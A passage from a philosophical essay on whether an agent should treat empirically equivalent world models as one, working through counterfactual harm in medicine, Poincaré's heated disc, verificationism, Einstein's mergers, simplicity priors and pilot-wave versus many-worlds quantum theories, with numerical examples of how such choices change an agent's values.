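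They also make an ethical argument. A doctor who always chooses the treatment with the higher recovery rate maximises the number of recoveries, so any rule that leads to different choices must reduce it. Suppose a doctor counts harm three times as heavily as benefit, and believes that the treatment that raises recovery from 21% to 49% benefits 49 patients in 100 and harms 21. The doctor values treating those 100 patients at 49 − 3 × 21 = −14 and withholds the treatment, so 28 fewer of them recover. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) likewise warns that when the outcome is death, policies based on counterfactual harm will generally let more people die.

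This is a strong reason not to weigh harm too heavily, but it doesn't show that the weighting is meaningless. If anything, it depends on the doctor's values being clear enough to have bad consequences. It also doesn't apply when the survival rates are equal. In our example, a doctor who refuses to give the drug for fear that the reversal model is true does not reduce the number of survivors.

A verificationist could argue that the doctor is confused because there is no fact about what would have happened, not just because nobody can know it. If chance decides whether a patient lives only after the doctor has acted, perhaps nothing makes it true that a particular treated patient would have lived untreated. But this depends on how the disease and the drug work, so the argument is more plausible in some cases than in others. If someone with a mild cold dies of an allergic reaction to a pill,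 most people would accept that the person would have lived without the pill.

A verificationist could also try to show that such values lead to inconsistent choices. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) responds to several critics who make this charge. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, for example, consider a Russian roulette player who must choose between a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. Suppose the player assigns a value of 1 to surviving the riskier option when the safer one would have been fatal, but only ½ to surviving the safer option when the riskier one would have been fatal. If the outcomes are independent, the riskier option is worth 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the safer one is worth ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42, so the player chooses the greater chance of death.

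Koch and colleagues agree that this is absurd in Russian roulette, but they give a setting where the same numbers could make sense. A judge must choose between releasing people and imposing cash bail. Bail would prevent the rearrest of about 14% of them but cause the rearrest of about another 12%. A judge might reasonably care more about the harm bail causes than the harm it prevents.

They also prove that preferences like these satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for representing an agent's preferences by expected utility. This requires the outcomes that the agent ranks to include what would have happened under the other options. If we describe the options only by what actually happens, the agent's preferences can be circular, because an option's value depends on which alternatives were available.

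The doctor's values can therefore be consistent. To merge the two drug models, the doctor would have to accept a further axiom, which requires an agent to be indifferent between situations that have the same survival rates under every option and differ only in who would survive under each one. Koch and colleagues show that an agent that satisfies the standard axioms also satisfies this one if and only if its utility function is additive. The doctor's utility function is not additive, so the extra axiom doesn't follow from the standard ones, and a verificationist would need a separate argument for it.

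As with the missing person, the reply depends on whose observations count. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay saw no point in arguing about whether anything exists outside one's light cone, since both sides expect the same experiences. Another described a box that tortures a person for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. This reader thought the torture very bad even though nobody outside the box would ever observe it. A verificationist can agree by counting the victim's observations. But then the colonists' observations must count too, so the two models of the spaceship are not equivalent, and caring about the colony is no longer confused. The drug models would still be equivalent, because no observer could see the same patient both treated and untreated.

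Finally, a verificationist should be able to say what the agent ought to value instead. This was easy in the temperature example, because motion relative to the air gives people everything they want from a warm room. For the doctor, the obvious replacement is the number of survivors, which gives the same score to a drug that does nothing and to one that kills 50 people while saving 50 others. A doctor who cares about not killing patients would not accept this as a clearer statement of the same goal.

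## Reasons to treat equivalent models as one

A verificationist has trouble saying what the doctor should value instead of not killing patients. In physics, it is often easier to replace a value that depends on an undetectable difference, so the best-known case for treating equivalent models as one comes from there, specifically from the measurement of space.

### Poincaré's heated world

Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), imagined a world inside a large sphere of radius *R*. It is hottest at the centre and cools to absolute zero at the surface, so that the temperature at a distance *r* from the centre is proportional to *R*² − *r*². All bodies expand and contract with temperature in the same proportion, and a body that moves takes on the temperature of its new surroundings at once. Philosophers usually discuss a flat version, the heated disc. A small rod of length 1 at the centre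 has the length

(*R*² − *r*²)/*R*²

when someone carries it to a distance *r*.

The inhabitants can't discover the shrinking with a ruler, because the ruler shrinks with them. Their steps get shorter as they walk outward, so they never reach the edge, and they conclude that their world is infinite. Poincaré also let light bend by a matching law, so that what the inhabitants see agrees with what they touch. A thermometer wouldn't reveal the shrinking either. In *Facts and conventions on Poincaré’s disc*, Gömöri supposes that they read temperature by laying a rod along a column of mercury. The rod and the column shrink together, so the reading is the same everywhere.

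Suppose the inhabitants lay *n* rods end to end, outward from the centre. A very short piece of rod, d*n*, covers a distance

d*r* = (1 − *r*²/*R*²) d*n*

and adding up the pieces gives

*r* = *R* tanh(*n*/*R*)

The function tanh is close to *n*/*R* when *n* is small and levels off at 1 when *n* is large, so no number of rods reaches the edge. For a disc with *R* = 10, the formula gives these results:

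| Rods laid outward from the centre | Distance covered if space is flat | Length of a small rod there, relative to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.62 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7.62 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 9.64 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 9.99 | 0.001 |

In Euclid's geometry, a circle ten rods from the centre should measure about 63 rods around, but the inhabitants would count 114. They could conclude that rods keep their length and space is curved, with the hyperbolic geometry that Lobachevsky and Bolyai discovered, in which a circle's circumference grows faster than in proportion to its radius. Or they could conclude that space is flat and heat distorts everything. The circle then has a radius of 7.62 full-length rods and a circumference of 47.9, and 114 rods fit around it because each has shrunk to 0.42 of its full length. Both explanations predict the same result for every measurement.

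### How far Poincaré took the point

Poincaré held that asking whether Euclid's geometry is true makes no more sense than asking whether the metric system is true. He wrote, "One geometry cannot be more true than another; it can only be more convenient."

Poincaré's reason was that measurements relate bodies to other bodies and never to space itself. Someone who measures every piece of wood in a ship, he wrote, is no closer to knowing the captain's age. He also imagined that the heated sphere contained some bodies that expand a lot and others that hardly expand. Measurements with the bodies that hardly expand would seem to show that Euclid's geometry is true, and measurements with the others would seem to show that it is false. He concluded that both sets of measurements were about the bodies.

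Poincaré thought that astronomers would face the same choice. If the apparent shifts in the positions of distant stars contradicted Euclidean geometry, astronomers could give up that geometry or say that light does not travel in straight lines. He expected everyone to prefer changing optics. Physicists later did the opposite when they accepted general relativity, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. His prediction about what they would find convenient was wrong, but that doesn't by itself show that they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Poincaré* (2013) reports a long-standing consensus that his view of geometry conflicts with general relativity, but also some recent defences of his view.

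Poincaré thought that experience guides scientists towards convenient conventions, so their choice is not arbitrary. He also rejected Édouard Le Roy's claim that conventions are widespread in science. An agent could therefore agree with Poincaré about the disc and still believe there is a fact about the missing person.

### Schlick and Reichenbach widen the argument

Moritz Schlick, a founder of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, gave the argument a broader basis. He divided scientific statements into definitions and empirical claims, and counted conventions as definitions. On his account, different geometries can describe the same physical world if we adjust the laws of physics to suit each one.

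In *Chasing Poincaré*, Stump calls this an influential misreading. Scientists can protect almost any hypothesis by changing others. If that made a hypothesis a convention, conventions would be everywhere in science, which Poincaré denied. Schlick's reading spread partly through Hans Reichenbach, another philosopher of physics. Schlick won him over in letters they exchanged after Reichenbach published a book on relativity in 1920.

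Reichenbach also removed a weakness in the example. Heat expands different materials by different amounts, and Roberts (2025) points out in *The Conventionality of Geometry Is Merely Incomplete* that the inhabitants could avoid the distortion by using a thermally insulated ruler. Reichenbach replaced heat with a "universal force", which affects all materials in the same way and cannot be blocked. The resulting theorem, which Acuña quotes in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, is that whatever geometry our instruments show, we can suppose that space has a different geometry and that a universal force deforms the instruments by just enough to hide it.

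The inhabitants then need to know the true lengths to find out whether a universal force is acting, and vice versa. Reichenbach avoided this circularity by denying that there are true lengths before someone defines them. A measurement needs a "coordinative definition", which ties a concept to a physical thing, such as a unit of length to a particular rod. Whether the rod keeps its length when it moves is part of the definition, so it isn't something to discover. He recommended setting all universal forces to zero. With that choice, the geometry of the disc is hyperbolic, and the flat description is the same theory in another language.

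### What happens to an agent that values length

Suppose an agent on the disc values roads by their length. It has a ten-rod road that starts at the centre. It can either extend this road to twenty rods or build a five-rod road from the centre in another direction.

In the curved description, the extension adds 10 units of length and the new road adds 5, so the agent extends the old road. In the flat description, the extension adds 9.64 − 7.62 = 2.02 units, while the new road adds 4.62. An agent that switched to the flat description and kept valuing "length" would build the new road, even though the switch changed nothing it could observe about either option.

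The switch would also change how the agent treats risk. Suppose it can have a ten-rod road for certain, or take an even chance of a forty-rod road or nothing. In the curved description, the gamble is worth ½ × 40 = 20 and the certain road is worth 10, so the agent gambles. In the flat description, the gamble is worth ½ × 9.99, or about 5, and the certain road is worth 7.62, so the agent takes the certain road. No road from the centre can be worth more than 10 in the flat description, which makes the agent less willing to gamble on long roads.

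The mistake is to translate the physics and leave the utility function as it was. Poincaré compared the relation between two geometries to a dictionary, with the terms of one in the left column and those of the other in the right. An agent that uses a dictionary for its predictions has to use the same dictionary for its values. If a road of *n* rods from the centre is worth *n* in the curved description, then a road that reaches a flat distance *r* is worth

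*U*(*r*) = *R* artanh(*r*/*R*)

where artanh undoes tanh. This gives 10 for *r* = 7.62 and 20 for *r* = 9.64, so the extension is worth 10 again and the agent makes its old choice. It can now use either description. The conversion passes the test for merging, because the agent gives matching roads the same value.

An agent that valued flat length from the start would be in a worse position, because the value it gave a road would depend on which flat description it used. Hyperbolic space looks the same from every point, so the inhabitants can't tell where the centre of the disc is. They can centre an equally good flat description on any point, so there are infinitely many flat descriptions that make the same predictions. A ten-rod road has a flat length of 7.62 if it starts at the centre, but only 2.02 if it runs outward from a point ten rods from the centre.

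The agent that defined temperature by motion through absolute space had the same problem, and the solution is similar. The number of rods in a road is the same in every description, and determines how long the road takes to walk and how much material it needs. An agent that wants roads for any ordinary reason therefore loses nothing by valuing the number of rods. But if an agent valued being at the true centre of the disc for its own sake, it would have to give up that goal, because the curved description has no centre.

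### The verificationist argument

Poincaré's argument applies only where a dictionary connects two descriptions, but verificationists have an argument that covers every pair of equivalent models. The same observations would confirm or refute two empirically equivalent theories, so if a theory's meaning consists only of those observations, the two theories mean the same thing. A utility function that scores them differently would then give two values to one state of affairs, like a person who would pay more to heat a room to 68 °F than to 20 °C.

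The argument is strongest when applied to how a word like "length" gets its meaning. People learn the word by comparing things with rulers, tapes and strides. If someone claims that all of these are distorted in the same way, and that a rod's real length differs from anything we could measure, it is unclear what would make "real length" refer to one hidden quantity rather than another. The disc, for example, has a different flat description for each choice of centre, and each description assigns its own "real" lengths. A verificationist can fairly ask anyone who believes in such a quantity how our words could refer to it.

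But the argument also applies outside geometry. *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton 2003) describes a rival to standard geology in which the world came into existence in 4004 BC with all its fossils already in place. In other versions, the world came into existence five minutes ago, with everyone's memories already in place. If theories with the same observable consequences mean the same thing, then standard geology and these rivals are all one theory.

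Suppose a woman remembers promising her late grandmother to look after a garden. She values keeping the promise at 10 and the work itself at −4. If the world is old, looking after the garden is worth 10 − 4 = 6. If the world began five minutes ago, there was no grandmother and no promise, so it is worth −4. A verificationist who treats the two theories as one has to say she is wrong to think it matters which is true. The verificationist could avoid this by counting the grandmother's own observations, as with the colonists beyond the horizon. But then the meaning of a statement can depend on observations that nobody alive could make, and verificationism no longer gives the woman a reason to ignore the difference.

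The principle is also hard to apply to single statements, because most scientific hypotheses imply nothing observable except in combination with others, and so have no confirming observations of their own. Acuña regards the verificationist criterion of meaning as untenable, and thinks the usual objections to it also apply to Reichenbach's view of geometry. Leitgeb, however, defends Carnap's version of the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* observes that treating equivalent rivals as notational variants requires very strong assumptions about how theoretical claims get their meaning. An agent that merges models for this reason alone makes its values depend on those assumptions.

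### Einstein's two mergers

An agent can also have reasons to treat a particular pair of models as one without accepting any general theory of meaning. The identical rivals response treats apparently rival theories as the same theory, and Frost-Arnold and Magnus find two examples of it in Albert Einstein's work.

The first reason comes from Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. When a magnet and a conductor move relative to each other, a current flows in the conductor. Physicists at the time explained this current differently depending on which of the two was really moving. If the magnet moved, it produced an electric field that drove the current. If the conductor moved, there was no electric field around the magnet, and an electromotive force arose in the conductor instead. Both explanations predicted the same current. For example, if a conductor half a metre long and a magnet with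 a field of 0.1 tesla pass each other at right angles at 2 metres a second, both give 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 volts.

Galileo had considered a similar case, in which people below the deck of a ship can't tell whether it is moving. Frost-Arnold and Magnus read him as an agnostic who thought there was a fact about the ship's motion that the people on board could not discover. Einstein concluded there was no such fact. The magnet and conductor move relative to each other, and the two explanations describe one situation.

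Suppose an agent wants there to be no electric field around the magnet. Before 1905, it had a reason to care which object was really moving, and it might have spent resources to keep the magnet at rest and move the conductor instead. If Einstein is right, whether there is an electric field depends on how the observer is moving, so the agent has to restate its goal. It might decide to care about the field that an instrument attached to the magnet would measure. That field is zero whether the magnet or the conductor moves, so the agent no longer has a reason to spend resources keeping the magnet at rest.

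The second example led to general relativity. A one-kilogram weight hangs from a spring in a closed cabin. If the cabin is at rest in a uniform gravitational field as strong as the Earth's, the spring pulls on the weight with a force of 9.8 newtons. The force is the same if the cabin is far from any source of gravity and accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The spring stretches in the first case because of the weight's gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, and in the second because of its inertial mass, which determines how strongly it resists acceleration.

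Experiments had shown that inertial and gravitational mass are equal to very high accuracy, but classical mechanics did not explain why. In a 1919 seminar in Berlin, which Reichenbach attended, Einstein said that he wanted to reduce this numerical equality to an essential one. If the two descriptions of the cabin describe the same situation, then the spring measures a single property in both cases, and the equality is no longer a coincidence. This explanation only works for a uniform field, and the field around a planet is not uniform.

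These examples support merging better than the verificationist argument does, because they give a reason beyond the lack of observable differences. Treating gravity and acceleration as one explained what had seemed a coincidence, but we solve no such puzzle by treating an old world and a five-minute-old world as the same.

Einstein had to remove absolute motion to treat the two accounts of the magnet as one. A reader who treats a French biochemistry textbook and its German translation as one theory can keep the amino acids and enzymes that appear in both. Frost-Arnold and Magnus point out that if we read the two accounts of the magnet as claims about absolute motion, neither is true, because there is no absolute motion. They argue that this is typical of serious cases, and that no rule determines when such a removal is justified. An agent that follows Einstein's example must therefore be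 willing to give up any goal that depended on what it removes.

### Norton's argument from short proofs

Norton is suspicious of every pair of theories that philosophers present as equivalent rivals. He argues that if we can prove in a few pages that two theories have the same observable consequences, the theories are probably so similar that they may well be two versions of one theory.

A theory has far too many observable consequences to list, so proving that two theories make the same predictions requires a compact description of those consequences. Normally we can give one only by using the theory's own theoretical terms. (If we could describe the consequences compactly without those terms, we wouldn't need the terms.) A short proof of equivalence therefore has to connect the theoretical terms of one theory with those of the other, which is unlikely to be possible unless the two have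 a similar structure.

If two theories make the same predictions and the terms of each convert into those of the other without loss, they are strong candidates for being one theory. Suppose instead that one theory contains an element with no counterpart in the other. Since the other theory makes the same predictions without that element, it is probably surplus structure that corresponds to nothing physical, and discarding it leaves one theory.

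Norton thinks that the history of physics fits this pattern. Physicists dropped Newton's state of absolute rest and the motionless ether that Hendrik Lorentz kept in his rival to special relativity. They also argued for years about the temperature of a moving body. If a body is at 20 °C by its own thermometer and passes at 60% of the speed of light, one proposal gives it a temperature of about −39 °C and another about 93 °C. According to Norton, the debate ended when physicists decided that the difference corresponded to nothing physical. An agent that wanted passing bodies to be at 20 °C would have had good reason to follow their own thermometers and ignore the debate.

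Norton doesn't extend this treatment to the theory that the world began in 4004 BC. To say which fossils the new world contained, a defender of the theory has to work out what an ancient Earth would have left behind, and then deny that there was one. Neither this theory nor the standard one can make its predictions without the supposedly surplus ancient Earth, and the fossils are good evidence for it. Norton calls such a denial "gratuitous impoverishment". The model in which the spaceship vanishes at the horizon seems to have the same fault. It uses the ordinary laws of motion to predict every signal the ship sends, then suspends those laws where nobody can check. If so, Norton's argument gives an agent no reason to drop the colony from its model.

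Norton's argument is weaker for an agent that can prove equivalence by calculation than for a philosopher who has to write a short proof. A computer can prove that the early-toss model is equivalent to the model with states A and B by comparing their predictions for every sequence of up to three steps. Neither model is a relabelling of the other, and the computer doesn't need to find any similarity between their hidden states. Such an agent can still use Norton's point about surplus structure, but not his inference from the shortness of the proof.

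Even a perfect conversion may not be enough where values are concerned. The doctor's two drug models also have a dictionary, which, for treated patients, translates "would have lived anyway" in the fixed-fate model as "saved by the drug" in the reversal model, and "would have died anyway" as "killed by the drug". The dictionary preserves everything the doctor observes, and a doctor who used it to convert their utility function would make the same choices under both models, but would then count killing a patient as no loss. The agent on the disc could accept its dictionary because "ten rods" and "a flat distance of 7.62 from the centre" describe the same road, including everything that made it valuable, but the doctor has no such reason to accept this one.

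Norton's conclusion allows for cases like this. He says that nothing compels us to treat equivalent theories as variants of one theory, and that someone can always insist they differ physically. He also holds that theories with the same observable consequences need not be equally well supported by those consequences, which gives an agent another way to choose between the theories.

### Is the choice only about words?

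Some critics accept that the two descriptions of the disc are equivalent but think the equivalence is trivial. Gömöri shows how the objection arises. "Water boils at 100" and "Water boils at 212" seem to contradict each other until someone adds the units. In the same way, the inhabitants can define the length of a road as the number of rods that fit along it, or multiply each rod by (*R*² − *r*²)/*R*² before adding them up. Their geometry is hyperbolic under the first definition and flat under the second. Both descriptions are true because "length" means something different in each. But we can change the meaning of any word, so the disc may not reveal anything special about geometry. Roberts finds versions of this complaint in the work of Arthur Eddington, Adolf Grünbaum and Hilary Putnam.

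Poincaré denied that he was only talking about words. He wrote that if some people used "bright" to mean dark, they would answer differently when asked whether it grows dark during an eclipse, but the difference would not matter.

Gömöri helps separate the two cases by quoting the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who proposed in 1969 that a convention is nontrivial to the extent that its existence depends on physical facts. We could swap the words "bright" and "dark" in any world, but the inhabitants of the disc can choose between their two definitions of length only because of how things behave there. According to Gömöri, it is an empirical law of their world that some choice of centre and radius makes the corrected lengths fit Euclid's geometry. If copper rods shrank more than wooden ones, a correction that worked for wood would fail for copper.

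The freedom to choose can also have limits. Roberts discusses a theorem about general relativity that James Weatherall and JB Manchak proved in 2014. If we replace the geometry of space and time with one that stretches it by different amounts in different places, no force of the standard kind can make bodies follow the paths they actually follow. Other philosophers have replied that a less standard kind of force would do, but if the freedom to choose a geometry were purely verbal, it would not depend on the kind of force used.

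In *Conventionalism*, Ben-Menahem gives another reason not to dismiss the example, which is that a convention is worth exposing when people are likely to mistake it for a truth. The agent that built the wrong road made this mistake when it assumed that "length" had to mean the same thing in both descriptions.

If the critics are right that the two descriptions differ only in the meanings of words, the agent has even more reason to give them the same values, since a new definition of "length" is no reason to build a different road. But the objection also limits how far the example supports merging other models. Redefining "length" leaves every road as it was, while reconciling the two stories about the missing person in this way would require defining "alive" to include a person who had died.

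## Reasons to treat equivalent models as different

Anyone who refuses to redefine "alive" in this way thinks the two stories about the missing person describe different worlds. Scientific realists agree. They usually argue both that theories can make all the same predictions and still describe different worlds, and that we can have good reason to believe one such theory rather than its rival.

A person can accept the claim about content and reject the claim about evidence, as van Fraassen does in his constructive empiricism. As Norton describes this view, we should accept what a theory implies about observable things and withhold judgement on the rest. Withholding judgement makes sense only if the rest is true or false.

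The claim about content is enough to block automatic merging. Take the woman who remembers promising her grandmother to look after a garden. Looking after it is worth 6 to her if the world is old and −4 if the world began five minutes ago. If she gives the old world probability *p*, the work is worth

6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4

so she should do it if *p* is above 0.4. The claim about content explains why *p* matters to her at all, and the claim about evidence concerns how high *p* should be. Suppose she thinks nothing favours either theory and sets *p* at ½. She still can't treat the theories as one, because a good argument for either would change *p*, and with it the value of the garden.

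### Meaningful claims that nobody can test

The simplest argument for the claim about content uses statements that we understand but can't test. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake. No experiment will ever check this. But the claim is false rather than meaningless, because the particles could have been arranged that way and weren't. If a statement's meaning consisted only of the evidence we could gather for or against it, this claim would have no meaning and so couldn't be false.

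Yudkowsky also answers the verificationist's question of how words can refer to things we can't detect. He says we can refer to anything we can reach from ourselves by following causes and effects in either direction. We can talk about a ship beyond the cosmological horizon because we saw the shipyard that built it and have often observed that objects don't spontaneously vanish. Several readers objected to the essay's larger suggestion that a universe is a connected fabric of causes and effects, arguing that causal diagrams are tools for people with limited knowledge and that a being who knew everything would have no use for them. This is a serious objection to a theory of what exists, but the claim about the cake is false even if the theory fails.

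An observer can only receive light from a limited region of space and time. Norton reports that Clark Glymour and David Malament described possible universes in which this region remains a small part of the whole, even for an observer who lives forever. Everything that observer sees is compatible with more than one universe, and two of these could contain different numbers of inhabited planets. Norton considers the example contrived, partly because the combined observations of all observers would determine which universe they were in, although nobody could collect them in one place.

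Realists can find a real difference between some equivalent theories without finding one in every pair. Alai (2019), in *The Underdetermination of Theories and Scientific Realism*, allows that there may be no fact about whether the universe is at absolute rest, but thinks realists should insist that there is a fact about the overall shape of spacetime.

One reader of *Belief in the Implied Invisible* objected that existence is a relation between things, so a photon stops existing relative to us once it can no longer affect us. Another asked whether passengers on the colony ship should worry that the Earth will stop existing during their journey. Someone with the relational view could answer that it will stop existing relative to the passengers but not relative to the people living on it. This is consistent, but it gives the passengers no reason to stop caring about those people. The passengers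 would only have to say that they care about people who exist relative to themselves, even if those people no longer exist relative to the passengers.

### The same consequences, but different support

In a 1991 paper, Laudan and Leplin argued that the range of possible observations keeps changing, and that an observation can support one theory more than another even when both have the same observable consequences.

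Laudan and Leplin pointed out that a theory can have true consequences that don't support it. Norton repeats their example of the hypothesis that reading scripture regularly brings on puberty in boys. It correctly implies that boys who read scripture regularly will reach puberty, but every sensible alternative implies this too. An observation can also support a claim that doesn't imply it. One black crow is evidence that the next crow will be black, though neither fact follows from the other.

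This allows evidence from one field to favour a theory in another. Suppose hypotheses V and W make the same predictions about some subject, and exactly one of them is true. A broader theory T has probability ½ and implies both V and a hypothesis H about a different subject. If T is false, H has probability 0.2, and V and W are equally likely whether or not H is true. At first, V has probability

½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75

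which makes it three times as probable as W. Then experiments show that H is true. The probability of T rises to 0.5/0.6, or 5/6, and the probability of V rises to

5/6 + 1/6 × ½ = 11/12

V is now eleven times as probable as W, although nobody has made a new observation about the subject they both describe.

Alai gives a real example from Pablo Acuña and Dennis Dieks. The orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight by the Sun don't follow from special relativity, but they support general relativity, which supports special relativity. Lorentz's ether theory makes the same predictions as special relativity but doesn't get this support.

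Samir Okasha objected that the argument relies on a bad principle, that a statement supports anything that implies it. Suppose we toss two fair coins and the first lands heads. This supports the statement that both landed heads, raising its probability from ¼ to ½. That statement implies that the second coin landed heads. If evidence for a statement always supported whatever the statement implies, the first toss would be evidence about the second, and by the same reasoning any statement would support any other. Alai repairs the argument by letting evidence support only what we strictly need to explain it, which excludes the second coin landing heads. The objection fails against the example of T for a similar reason. T gives H and V a common source, so they tend to be true together, while nothing connects the two coins in this way.

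Norton makes a more general case by surveying the main accounts of how evidence supports theories. The idea that a theory gains support from anything it implies is too permissive for any scientist to use. If a theory predicts an eclipse, the same theory combined with an unrelated claim predicts it too, so the eclipse would also support the combination. The accounts that philosophers take seriously add requirements that can distinguish between theories with the same consequences.

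| Kind of account | Basic idea | What can favour one of two equivalent theories |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive generalisation | An instance supports a generalisation | The evidence may bear on particular hypotheses that only one theory contains |
| Hypothetical induction | True consequences support a hypothesis that also meets some further condition | One theory may be simpler, explain more or come from a more reliable method |
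| Probabilistic induction | Evidence changes degrees of belief by the rules of probability | One theory may have been more probable from the start |

Most of these accounts leave open whether evidence always picks out one theory, and Norton doesn't conclude that it does. But the accounts explain why the fossil record can support an ancient Earth more than a world that began in 4004 BC. Geologists can use the record to date the standard geological eras precisely, while nothing in it favors 4004 BC over 8008 BC or any other recent date.

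### The limit for complete world models

For an agent, the last row of the table matters most. If A and B are complete world models, then by the rules of probability

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

Empirically equivalent models give the same probability to any data, so their likelihood ratio is always 1 and the agent's observations can never change the odds between them.

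The example of T does not contradict this, because V and W agreed about only one subject. The experiments on H raised V's probability by ruling out combinations in which H is false, which made up most of W's probability. They did not change the ratio between two complete models that agree about both subjects, one in which T is true and one in which T is false but H and W are true. The probabilities of these models start at 0.5 and 0.05 and become 10/12 and 1/12, so the ratio stays at ten to one.

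Laudan and Leplin's argument helps an agent whose models each cover part of the world, as a scientist's theories do. An agent comparing complete, strictly equivalent models can favour one only if it had a reason to do so before making any observations.

### What the laws imply, and what someone adds

*Belief in the Implied Invisible* offers such a reason. Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon into the empty space between galaxy superclusters, where it eventually goes permanently out of reach, like the colony ship. He thinks we should believe it still exists, but he doesn't want this to justify believing in every undetectable thing someone proposes.

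The essay measures simplicity as AIXI does, by the length of a model's program, with each extra bit halving the model's initial probability. The memory the program needs to run doesn't count. The same equations can apply to any number of things, so a program that already describes one galaxy can describe a billion more with little or no extra code. A rule that photons disappear when they pass out of reach would have to be added to the program, which would make it longer.

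Yudkowsky also gives a historical reason for not penalising a theory for the number of objects it posits. The universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so a version of Occam's razor that penalised extra stars would often have favoured the wrong theory.

Suppose the rule that makes a ship vanish at the horizon takes 20 bits to specify. The model with that rule then starts out 2²⁰ (about a million) times less probable than the model without it, so an agent deciding whether to found the colony should act almost as if it were certain that the colonists would go on existing. A model in which the world began in 4004 BC also needs extra bits. It takes about 32 to specify one year out of the last four billion, plus more for the rule that nothing existed before then. The vaguer theory that the world is younger than it looks still needs bits for the rule, but not for a date.

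Yudkowsky calls the photon an implied invisible. Its continued existence follows from laws we believe because they are simple and have passed many tests, so it needs no separate evidence. If we believed without evidence that the photon had hit a speck of dust, we would be adding an invisible event that the laws don't imply. Yudkowsky suggests leaving such additions at their prior probability.

The missing person is a case of this second kind. The laws of physics permit both stories and neither needs a special rule, so neither is much simpler than the other. The agent can still use ordinary statistics to estimate how likely each one is. If 60% of people who disappeared in similar circumstances turned out to be alive, it can give the happier story a probability of no more than 0.6, since that story also requires the person to be happy. No observation will ever change that figure, but the agent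 can reasonably act on it.

One reader objected that the positions of particles are as much a part of the program as the laws. Yudkowsky partly concedes this in his essay, saying that positions count towards a model's length if its predictions depend on exact positions. A model can therefore include extra objects without getting longer only if they follow from laws and starting conditions that it already needs. The colony roughly meets this condition because the model already includes the ship and its crew, but a second colony that nobody launched would not.

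### Whether simplicity is a sign of truth

An empiricist can reply that we prefer simple theories because they are easier to use, which is no reason to think them true. Alai reports a version of this reply from Acuña and Dieks, who argue that simplicity and explanatory power are vague and that people judge them differently depending on their interests, so they look more like matters of convenience than evidence.

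*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) shows that any theory, however complicated, can be rewritten as one very short law, Ξ = 0, by introducing a suitable new symbol Ξ. Any theory that fits the data therefore looks simple in some language.

Program length has the same weakness. The vanishing rule took 20 bits in one programming language, but another language could have a one-bit instruction for deleting whatever crosses the horizon. In that language, the odds against the rule would be two to one instead of a million to one. An agent that uses program length to choose between equivalent models needs a reason to prefer one language, and it can't get that reason from observation.

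Scorzato thinks we can exclude tricks like Ξ. A scientist who states a theory also has to list the quantities that we can measure directly, and we can't in general measure Ξ as a single value with a margin of error. Scorzato proposes comparing theories by their shortest formulations that respect this limit. Even if this works, it gives realists less than they want, because Scorzato aims to describe how scientists choose theories and explicitly does not try to show that the theories they choose are more likely to be true.

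Alai replies to the empiricist that prediction also requires simplicity. Scientists choose the smoothest of all the curves that fit a set of measurements. The agent with a hundred noon readings of 20 °C does the same if it expects 20 °C again tomorrow. Anyone who only wanted to fit past observations could list them. Alai also notes that astronomers accepted the Copernican system before spaceflight provided direct evidence against its rivals.

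So an empiricist can't dismiss simplicity altogether, but its two uses differ. Tomorrow's temperature will test the agent's trust in the simple curve, whereas no observation can test its trust in the simpler of two equivalent models. Simple theories have a record of predicting well, but we need a further assumption to trust simplicity where no prediction could fail. That assumption seems reasonable for the photon, since it would be odd to rely on a law up to the horizon and assume that it fails just beyond. The fact that a model is many bits shorter in some arbitrary language is much weaker evidence that it is true.

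If the empiricist is right, realists have to give up their claim about evidence, and the agent would have no good way to decide how probable each model is. But realists could keep their claim about content, so the agent would still be wrong to treat the models as one.

### Pilot waves and many worlds

Quantum mechanics provides a pair of theories that physicists take seriously. *What you always wanted to know about Bohmian mechanics* follows the philosopher Tim Maudlin in explaining the problem that both theories try to solve. Three claims cannot all be true: the wave function describes a system completely, it always follows the same linear equation, and every measurement has a single definite result.

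Pilot-wave theory, which de Broglie presented in 1927 and David Bohm revived in 1952, gives up completeness. It includes particles that always have definite positions, and the wave steers them. In suitable units, a particle of mass *m* at position **x** moves according to

*m* d**x**/d*t* = ∇*S*

where *S* is the phase of the wave function. The many-worlds theory, which goes back to Hugh Everett, has the same wave function and no such particles. It gives up single results instead, so that every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the wave function.

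Pilot-wave theory reproduces the usual quantum probabilities if the particles start out distributed according to |ψ|², the square of the wave function's magnitude. *Cosmology as Representation* (Profumo, 2026) expresses the common view that pilot-wave theory and standard quantum mechanics make the same observable predictions but differ sharply over what exists.

Valentini (2008), in *De Broglie-Bohm Pilot-Wave Theory*, imagines an experimenter who will stay at home if a quantum measurement gives +1 and go on holiday if it gives −1. The wave function splits into two branches, one for each result, and the particles end up in the holiday branch. Pilot-wave theory, as usually read, implies that there is now one experimenter, who is on holiday, whereas the many-worlds theory implies that there are two, one at home and one on holiday.

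Suppose an agent adds 1 to its utility for each happy person and subtracts 0.5 for running the experiment. In pilot-wave theory, the experiment yields 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 the agent would get by leaving the experimenter alone. In the many-worlds theory, it yields 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent should run it. Another agent might weight each person by the squared size of their branch, which here is ½. It would get ½ + ½ − 0.5 = 0.5 under both theories and would never run the experiment. Only the second agent could merge the theories without losing anything.

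### Do the empty branches contain people?

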